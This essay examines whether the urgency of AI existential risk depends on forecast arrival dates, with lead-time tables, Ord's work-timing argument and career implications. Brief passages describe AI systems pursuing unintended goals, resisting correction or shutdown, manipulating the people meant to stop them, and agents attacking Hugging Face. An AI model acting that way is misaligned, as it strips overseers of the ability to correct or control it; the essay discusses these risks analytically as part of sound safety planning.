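# Does the urgency of AI existential risk depend on when advanced AI arrives, and what should a change of view mean for a career?

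## What urgency means and how a forecast date enters into it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or some other catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In the scenario researchers discuss most, companies build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work but pursue goals nobody meant to give them, and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. In other scenarios, a small group of people uses very capable AI to do harm, for example by developing new weapons or overthrowing a government. Researchers at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government bodies work on lowering the risk. Many of them came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or working time does the most good.

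The arrival date of advanced AI is relevant to whether someone should work on AI risk now, but reasoning from the date can treat separate questions as one, and those questions can have quite different answers. People in this field often explain their choice of work with a date. They reason that the work cannot wait if advanced AI is five years away, but that malaria or factory farming can come first if it is fifty years away.

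Importance is how much is at stake. Extinction would kill everyone alive and, on many ethical views, the loss would also include everyone who would otherwise have lived later. That loss is roughly as large in 2060 as in 2030. Probability is how likely the catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Such an estimate doesn't imply a date, since someone can believe that advanced AI will arrive in 2028 and probably go well, or in 2060 and probably go badly. In practice, pessimism and early dates tend to go together because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare.

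The urgency of a piece of work is the value lost by doing it later instead of now. A tax return due at midnight is urgent but matters very little. Deflecting an asteroid certain to strike in two hundred years would matter enormously, but if the mission took ten years to build, engineers would lose almost nothing by starting next year instead of this year. Because urgency is a property of the work and not of the problem, two people who fear the same risk and accept the same forecast can face very different degrees of urgency if one is drafting a bill and the other is starting a doctorate.

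### A forecast is a spread of years

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. People usually quote it as one year, but a careful forecaster spreads probability over many. The mode of this distribution is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival has a 10% chance to the year by which it has a 90% chance.

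For AI these numbers can be far apart because the distributions are skewed. Advanced AI cannot arrive before today, but it could take a century. Earlier in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, published a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

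A forecast's most likely year can mislead readers if the median is later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who treated 2027 as a deadline would have been planning around a year that the forecasters themselves thought would probably pass without superhuman AI.

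### Timeline to what?

Forecasters also mean different things by arrival. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A later milestone is automated AI R&D, when AI systems can do AI research without human researchers. It gets special attention because each generation of systems might then build a better one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

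A forecast that doesn't define its milestone is close to useless for planning. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to score it in a year's time.

Someone choosing a career needs to know how long their work can still change the outcome, so even a well-defined capability may be the wrong thing for them to forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists as one possible milestone a point of no return, after which human decisions make no practical difference, and this could come well before or well after any given capability. The blog Multiplier proposes that the default timeline should describe when people make the most important decisions about AI. It should be a distribution,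 because some of those decisions have probably happened already and others will come after very powerful systems arrive.

A person can expect automated AI research soon and still think that most of what matters comes later. Multiplier roughly translates the views of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, into a 25% chance that AI R&D is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. When asked how the important decisions are spread over time, Greenblatt endorsed something like 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. The midpoint of the decisions therefore falls in 2033–2036, roughly two to six years after the midpoint for automation. These are rough numbers from a conversation.

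### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

The prominent forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is close to automated AI R&D. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, even the member who expected the researcher milestone soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

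Their main evidence was a report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, then made several projections. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. An exponential curve fitted to workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

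That last date depends entirely on METR's estimate, which outsiders cannot properly check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Sceptics of a runaway acceleration also point out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

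Some who take the new evidence seriously stop short of the AI Futures Project's conclusion. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050, according to Lee. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

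Different definitions do not explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Apart from the limit on cost, the panel's AGI is an easier target than the AI Futures Project's AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, yet the panel's median is more than twenty years later. Timing explains some of the difference, since the panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report. The panel's track record also matters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but still erred on the slow side. That is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, though people can underestimate eighteen months of progress and still be right that the last part of the job will take a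 long time.

As of December 2026, some serious forecasters give central dates for the arrival of advanced AI that are more than two decades apart. How much this gap matters for a plan depends on how long the plan takes to produce results.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that a piece of work has a lead time of *L* years. The lead time runs from the start of the work to its effect on the world, so it takes in any training beforehand and the time that other people need to adopt the result. Suppose also that the work helps only if it takes effect before advanced AI arrives, *T* years from now, where *T* is uncertain. Someone who starts today is in time if *T* is greater than *L*. Someone who first waits *w* years is in time only if *T* is greater than *L* + *w*. Waiting therefore makes the difference between success and failure in exactly those cases where AI arrives after the first finishing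 date but no later than the second, and the chance of this is

P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *w*).

The urgency of the work, meaning the value lost by waiting, is that probability multiplied by what the work would be worth if it came in time.

The simplest distribution for *T* to use as an illustration gives AI the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. Nobody proposes this as a real forecast, but it is convenient because the median determines the rest of the distribution. With a median of *m* years, the chance that AI has not arrived after *t* years is 2 to the power −*t*/*m*. A median of 5 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 13%, a median of 12 years to about 5.6%, and a median of 30 years to about 2.3%. The table gives the probability that a two-year wait makes the work too late.

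| Lead time of the work | Median 5 years | Median 12 years | Median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 years | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| 10 years | 6% | 6% | 4% |

As people usually assume, delaying work that takes a year loses more when AI is expected sooner. The effect is weaker for work that takes five years. For work that takes ten, moving the median forecast for AI's arrival from 12 years away to 5 makes no real difference to the loss from delay. A nearer date raises the chance that AI arrives in any given year, but it also raises the chance that AI arrives before the ten years are up, in which case it did not matter when the work began.

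The pattern reverses when the forecast date is even closer. With a median of one year, a crude stand-in for the view that automated AI R&D will come in 2027, a two-year wait has about a 38% chance of ruining one-year work but only about a 2% chance of ruining five-year work. A five-year project is most urgent when the median is about four years away, and less urgent when it is sooner or later than that.

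Urgency depends on how the date compares with the work's lead time, so a near date does not make every kind of work urgent. Work that cannot finish in time gains nothing from haste. With a median arrival time of 5 years, a ten-year project has only a 25% chance of finishing in time even if it starts today, compared with 56% for a median of 12 years and 79% for a median of 30. Someone who comes to believe in the early date therefore has good reason to look for quicker work and not much reason to hurry the ten-year project.

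Someone already committed to a kind of work may care instead about the share of its remaining expected value that a delay destroys. If the yearly chance of advanced AI arriving is constant, that share is the same for every lead time. A two-year wait destroys about 24% of the remaining value with a median of 5 years, 11% with a median of 12 and 4.5% with a median of 30. By this measure, an earlier date always makes delay worse. But the remaining value of a long project may already be small, and the probabilities in the table are the better guide for someone still choosing between projects.

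Real forecasts are more concentrated than this one. If somebody puts 40% of their probability between five and seven years from now, delaying a five-year project by two years loses 40% of its value, whatever the median is. The formula also assumes that work has full value if it is finished before arrival and none if it is finished after. If important decisions continue after arrival, as they do in Greenblatt's figures, late work keeps some of its value and the loss from waiting is smaller. Finally, the formula assumes that waiting has no benefit, which is false for anyone who would spend the time learning something useful.

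### Dangers that build up and dangers that come with a transition

The formula is based on the idea that the risk comes with an event, which is not true of many risks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and the total danger grows with the time spent in it. For example, each year that humanity cannot deflect asteroids brings a small chance of a fatal impact. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is over. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the chance of being blown up. He treats the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as mainly a step risk.

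Delay affects state risks and step risks differently. If a state risk is 0.2% a year and a measure would halve it, putting the measure off for two years lowers the probability of survival by about 0.2 percentage points. We can calculate this without a forecast because the danger is present the whole time. With a step risk, delaying the start of protective work does harm only if it makes the work late for the transition. This is why a forecast date matters much more for AI risk than for asteroid risk.

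It also explains why postponing the transition does not by itself reduce the risk from it. If building superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, building it twenty years later with the same knowledge and institutions still carries a 15% chance. The delay also exposes the world to twenty more years of state risks, which at 0.1% a year add about a 2% chance of catastrophe. Postponement helps if people use the time, such as to learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend or to agree on rules for building them. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2027.

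The same reasoning applies when a forecast moves later even though nobody has delayed AI. Someone who learns that advanced AI is thirty years away rather than five learns that there is more time to prepare. Whether the risk is smaller depends on what people do with the extra years.

Part of the risk from AI is a state risk. Once many people have access to AI that could help them build weapons, the danger of misuse continues for as long as they have that access and defences lag behind. Every year of delay after the capability exists therefore adds to this part of the risk.

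### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

How much is lost by waiting also depends on how much good the work would do. Effective altruists commonly estimate this from a problem's importance, discussed above, and its tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much progress extra work would make. A problem is more tractable if doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it than if it would solve only a hundredth. Neglectedness is how little work others do on the problem. One more researcher raises the total effort by 1% in a field of a hundred but by only 0.01% in a field of ten thousand, so a newcomer to the smaller field will tend to achieve more. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of how much good one extra person does.

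A problem can score highly on all three factors while being decades off, because none of them is a date. But neglectedness and tractability can both change with time. If world leaders begin to take AI risk seriously in the 2030s, a person who starts working on it then will join a much larger field. It is also easier to find useful work on AI systems that resemble today's, built by known companies, than on systems whose design nobody can yet guess. Multiplier draws on Greenblatt for both points, as reasons to think that a person's work counts for more if AI comes early.

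Leverage is how much good a given amount of work does if advanced AI arrives at a given time. The table above leaves it out, so work that is in time for an arrival in 2032 in effect counts the same as work that is in time for an arrival in 2060. Leverage can be included by weighting each possible arrival date by the leverage the work would have then. With a median of 12 years until arrival, a two-year delay to five-year work has an 8% chance of making it too late. If the work would do twice as much good in those cases as it does on average, the expected loss from the delay is the same as a 16% chance would give without the weighting. If it would do half as much, the loss is equivalent to a 4% chance. Two people who agree on every probability in a forecast can therefore still disagree by a factor of four about how much good would be lost by waiting.

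## Whether the risk would be urgent even if advanced AI were decades away

Ten years ago it took a long argument to persuade people that human-level AI had even a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, so those who disagreed about urgency mostly had distant dates in mind. Some thought preparation should begin at once whatever the date, while others thought work on the problem would achieve nothing until the technology was much closer.

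### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day die of pollution there, he said, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Ng repeated the comparison in March 2016 and, according to Fortune (2016), said he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

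Ng was making two claims, that the danger is remote and that work on it would be useless, and either could be true without the other. He has since stopped relying on the first. In New Delhi in October 2026, he compared AI to aviation, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly, but they have made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and he thinks they are now doing the same for AI. Ng still calls talk of extinction ridiculous, and he believes companies encourage it to attract investors and get governments to block their competitors. But if engineers are already working through the problems of controlling AI, productive work on the danger is already possible.

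### Preparing for a distant arrival

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Ng's original remark in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that when to worry depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start an emergency project immediately rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Russell also thought Ng's Mars comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would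 breathe there.

In Russell's most quoted comparison, which Time recounts from his book *Human Compatible*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30–50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell had used an earlier version in a 2014 newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

This is the lead-time argument from the previous section, with the added point that people who don't know the lead time should allow for a long one. It is a good reason to start early, but the asteroid comparison makes the task look clearer than it is. Astronomers could measure an asteroid's orbit decades ahead, so engineers would know from the start what they had to deflect. The aliens are a closer match for AI, because humanity knows little about them beyond roughly when they will arrive. A sensible government would probably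 train people, set up institutes and try to find out what the aliens want before designing defences against weapons nobody had seen.

Russell's urgency also depends on the solution he proposes. He argues that researchers must replace the standard way of building AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it, and rebuild the foundations of the field. That could easily take decades. Someone who thinks repairing existing systems will be enough has less reason to start so early.

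Other critics see little need to prepare because they expect humanity to have many chances to prevent a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as an argument from checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off. They could refuse at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the later checkpoints would help much, because a superintelligence could probably acquire resources without human help and manipulate the people meant to stop it.

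The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build one. To refuse at the right moment, people would need tests that reveal when a system is dangerous, and rival companies and governments would need to have already agreed how to respond to the results. Both would take years to prepare, so anyone relying on that checkpoint has a reason to start early.

### A small chance of early arrival

Russell's argument would apply even if everyone knew that advanced AI was fifty years away. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), instead relies on uncertainty about when it will arrive, and aims to make as few assumptions as possible. Chappell argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of it arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.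 Even if progress is gradual, he argues, people could lose control of their future bit by bit. He thinks society should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, and that a 1% chance within a decade is easily enough to qualify. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions. Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posted the argument, set a higher bar and treat a 10% chance of AGI within ten years as the start of crunch time.

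A forecast can meet these thresholds even if its median is distant. Under the previous section's illustrative assumption that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, a median of 30 years gives a 21% chance of arrival within ten years. The ten-year chance stays above 10% for any median under about 66 years, and above 1% for any median under about 690 years. Someone who thinks that several breakthroughs must come first would put less probability on the early years, but would need to be very sure of that view to go below 1%.

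The first commenter to reply to Chappell thinks that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and that language models lack abilities they would need, such as recognising what they cannot do and then learning it efficiently. Excitement about early progress has misled people before. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and the first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. Chappell answered that we should consider superintelligence more likely in decades of extraordinary progress than in ordinary ones. Even if Lovelace's contemporaries thought it 99% likely that they would soon hit an obstacle, they could reasonably have given rapid progress a small chance of continuing.

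Recent experience counts against confident dismissals. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, and AI did so in July of that year. One surprise doesn't prove that every 1% should be higher, but it makes a number far below 1% harder to defend. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the related mistake of reasoning that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. People who have no idea when something will arrive cannot rule out that it will arrive soon.

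Still, Chappell also needs the premise that investigation and precautions would do some good. The same commenter objected that even at 1%, AI safety would be a poor use of effort, because companies, governments and universities already work on it and nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The value of the work depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives. A programme that removed a hundredth of the danger would save 80,000 lives in expectation, while one that removed a millionth would save eight.

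Chappell said that he didn't know enough about AI safety research to judge this objection. The objection was much stronger in 2015 than it is now. Discussing an attack by OpenAI's agents on the code-hosting platform Hugging Face, Ng himself described the causes as engineering problems to be solved. Engineers can study failures like this in existing systems, though it is still unclear whether the fixes will work on systems far more capable than people.

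A 1% risk of catastrophe can justify public spending, but it doesn't follow that a particular person should leave malaria research to work on reducing it. One participant in the discussion defended the 1% argument for society as a whole while donating to animal welfare.

### Whether a better forecast would change anyone's work

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people were paying too much attention to dates. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, he accepted that plans should differ depending on whether AGI is one year or a hundred years away, but thought most of the necessary work was the same for less extreme forecasts. He wanted companies to assess risks more rigorously and share what they learn about safety, governments to hire competent people and start regulating in earnest, and researchers to get on with basic safety and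 policy work. In his experience, even a correct forecast didn't help very much with preparation. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing text and images, but people still had to examine each system as it appeared and deal with risks nobody had foreseen.

Holly Elmore was blunter in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025). Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. She argued that a plan upset by every small change in the forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people give up projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which turned out to be worse.

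These are good arguments against constant replanning, but they don't show that the risk would be urgent if AI were decades away. Elmore starts from the premise that the danger is already too high and too close. Brundage comes closer to showing it, because much of the work on his list would help with the AI systems people already use, so it is worth doing soon whenever AGI arrives.

Readers of both posts also identified work that does depend on when advanced AI arrives. A technical researcher told Brundage that with five years left, it would make sense to scale up the best existing methods despite their flaws. With ten years, the researcher would look for new ideas that people could scale up later, and with 20, would concentrate on clarifying the problems and mentoring newcomers. The difference between five and ten years mattered a great deal to this person, but the difference between 20 and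 25 hardly mattered. Another commenter pointed out that if the chance of powerful AI in the next decade doubles, so does the amount worth spending on a measure that would help only in that decade. Brundage conceded that funding a preferred AI company might be more sensitive to dates than the policy work he had in mind. In the discussion of Elmore's post, someone argued that people seeking political influence should specialise in working with Republicans if transformative AI is likely before January 2029, whereas the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency after that.

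### Why some work is better done later

The philosopher Toby Ord made a much more careful case for waiting than Ng did. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he took the risk seriously and tried to determine which kinds of work are most valuable at each stage before it arrives. He described five effects.

Nearsightedness is the consideration that favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later discover that AI was not the largest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by starting later, when she knew better what to do. The formula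 in the previous section leaves out any benefit of waiting, but where nearsightedness is strong, waiting can achieve more than working now.

Course setting means changing the direction of a larger effort. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong risk, it gains more by discovering the mistake in the second year than in the twentieth.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do. A degree is more useful early in a career than late in it because there is more time to use it. Ord also includes political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

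Labour spent on growth now yields more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation can buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour far more, because recruits bring in others. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours later. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart, and that growth slows once the people who are easiest to reach have joined.

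Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they cannot start the tenth floor until they have finished the ninth. If making AI safe takes a long chain of discoveries, somebody has to start early. Russell's worry about unknown preparation time is largely about serial depth. Ord was least certain about this effect, and the examples he knew from business suggested that work needs to start only a couple of years ahead.

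Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He found it equally plausible that work on growth or on setting a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are measured against the same standard, an early hour of recruiting is worth a hundred early hours of research. But Ord based neither number on data or a model, and he called for more research on the question.

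Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect for the subject or gives a movement a shared focus. The first commenters in 2014 thought these exceptions mattered more than he allowed. One argued that talk about research attracts people who like to talk, so interesting research is a better way to attract people who want to do it. Concrete work also teaches people things about a problem that they would never learn by planning, and a movement that postpones its real work may break up before starting it. These objections make it hard to separate research from growth as neatly as the factor of a hundred suggests.

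Even if Ord's numbers are right, plenty of work would be urgent with AI thirty years away. People would lose a great deal by putting off training, recruiting and decisions about direction, though they could delay a technical fix for one particular design with little loss and possibly some gain.

### How much time growth needs

Ord's advice depends on the forecast, because growth takes time. If one hour of recruiting produces a hundred hours of work thirty years later, the return has grown by about 16.6% a year. The same rate produces much less work over a shorter period.

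| Years until advanced AI | Hours of later work from one hour of recruiting now |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 10 |
| 30 | 100 |

An hour spent recruiting returns about two hours of work after five years, which hardly justifies the wait, since recruits need training before they are much use. On these figures, the advice shifts towards direct work between five and ten years before advanced AI arrives. Nearsightedness should also be weaker by then, because researchers can experiment on systems closer to the ones they will have to make safe. The shift should come earlier if the research has to be done in a long series of steps. If those steps take fifteen years, someone has to start at least fifteen years ahead, even without a clear view of the systems the research is meant to make safe.

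Russell thinks that how far away advanced AI must be to justify waiting depends on the longest time preparation might reasonably take. If that is two years, most preparation for an arrival in 2060 can wait, but if it is forty, humanity is already late. He doesn't think anyone knows which is closer to the truth, so it is hard to name an arrival date this century for which he would advise waiting.

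### Ord's advice after twelve years

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the median for the leading AI researchers among them was 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away.

The expected arrival date of advanced AI hardly changed in the eight years to 2022. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 2041 for AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had just moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. About a third of the time that had remained before 2040 at the start of those eight years had therefore passed.

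Since then forecasts have spread out, from the AI Futures Project's 2027 to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, the same year that the leading researchers gave Ord. The 2014 advice needs little revision for anyone who accepts 2050, since they still have 24 years. Anyone who still expects 2040 has 14 years, enough for recruiting to yield roughly nine times what was put in, at the rate in the table. For someone who expects 2027, it is too late to begin a long programme of growth.

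It is easier to see why the advice made sense in 2014, when the field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed two main institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants. A little recruiting or fundraising could make a large difference to a field that size. Technical researchers also did not know what kind of systems they would be dealing with. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so nobody in 2014 could test a safety method on one. But if the field had done no research, it would have had nobody to train the people who joined later. Nobody can rerun the decade with more recruiting and less research to see which mattered more.

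Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, featured the paper again in January 2026 and asked readers whether, over the past decade, the movement should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One reader, Mjreard, thought effective altruists still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that other projects had repeatedly drained people and money from promising efforts at growth. He also acknowledged that the decade had been a marked success. Ulf Graf wanted effective altruists to learn from the School for Moral Ambition, which has persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre based her answer largely on the view that people who expect AI soon have more influence over the discussion than their forecasts deserve.

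Three replies are very little evidence, but Torres Latorre's points to a real difficulty, which is that people who expect advanced AI at different times are judging the field at different stages of its preparations. The field was a third of the way through them for someone who expects advanced AI in 2050, and almost finished for someone who expects it in 2027.

### What a long timeline means now

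Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that even cautious forecasts have become short by earlier standards. She describes how forecasts from company leaders and well-known sceptics now mostly fall between three and twenty years. People who say their timelines are long often mean ten to twenty years. Ord's recent essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, uses a median of 2045 as its example of a long timeline.

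This is truer of people who work on AI than of everyone else. One of Toner's readers reported that a room of computational physicists laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them, and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median is also a few years later than her range.

For anyone whose estimate falls within that range, though, much of the old dispute no longer applies. Ng's comparison with Mars depended on the danger being hundreds of years away. With a median of 20 years and a constant yearly chance of arrival, AI has a 29% chance of arriving within ten years, so the case for urgency no longer has to rest on Chappell's 1%. Russell's point about preparation is also easier to accept, since training a generation of researchers or negotiating a treaty could take up most of the time available.

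The remaining disagreement is about which work to do first, the question Ord raises. At the growth rate in the table, an hour of recruiting leads to about twenty hours of work over twenty years, but only about an hour and a half over three. Someone who expects AI in twenty years can therefore sensibly spend this year teaching students who will do the research later, while someone who expects it in three would do better to work with people who already have the skills.

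## The case for giving early arrival more weight than its probability

Several researchers think people should put more effort into preparing for early AI than its probability alone would suggest. Someone who sees a 20% chance of arrival within five years would then spend more than a fifth of their time preparing for it. They argue that the same work does more good if AI comes early, so even someone who thinks early arrival unlikely may do best to plan mainly for it. Greenblatt, for example, thinks most people should focus on early dates. At a 20% chance, preparing for early arrival is the better choice if an hour of it would do more than four times as much good if AI comes early as an hour of preparing for later arrival would do if AI comes later.

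On some views, early arrival is likely. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives automated AI R&D at least a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Greenblatt's April estimate, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, was a bit below 30%, almost double his previous one. Anyone who agrees with Clark can plan for early arrival on probability alone, so the argument about leverage matters more to people with later forecasts. Even someone whose median is 2050 should see about a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2035, if they think AI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does.

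### Why a smaller total makes each hour count for more

If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each will have done a larger share of the work. This matters only if returns diminish, meaning an extra year of work adds less when others have already done a lot.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a reason to expect this in research. Suppose that a problem takes some fixed amount of work to solve, and that nobody knows the amount even to the nearest factor of ten. It might take as little as *x* or as much as *y*. A simple way to represent this ignorance is to treat every doubling between *x* and *y* as equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. The chance of success after *z* units of work is then

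ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

and one more unit adds about 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

If making AI safe will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling of the total work done before the deadline adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.014 points if that total will be 1,000 researcher-years, but only a tenth of that if it will be 10,000. The total includes future work as well as work already done.

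The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this result to compare preparing for AI that arrives soon with preparing for AI that arrives later. By "soon" he meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, which from 2015 runs to 2035. By "later" he meant 20–70 years. He left out the possibility that AI takes even longer, because current work would probably matter less then. The value of a little extra work on the soon case, divided by the value of the same amount on the later case, is

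*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

S stands for soon and L for later. For each case, *p* is the probability and *r* is all the relevant work that people will have done before AI arrives. The term *n* allows for nearsightedness, Ord's point that people working long before a threat appears cannot see clearly what will help. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. The last row of the table uses a different version of the model, in which *h* is the work people have already done.

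| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Extra work on the soon case was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though these researchers mostly thought the soon case much less likely. With the other medians unchanged, work on the soon case would have been worth more if that case was more than a fifteenth as likely as the later one.

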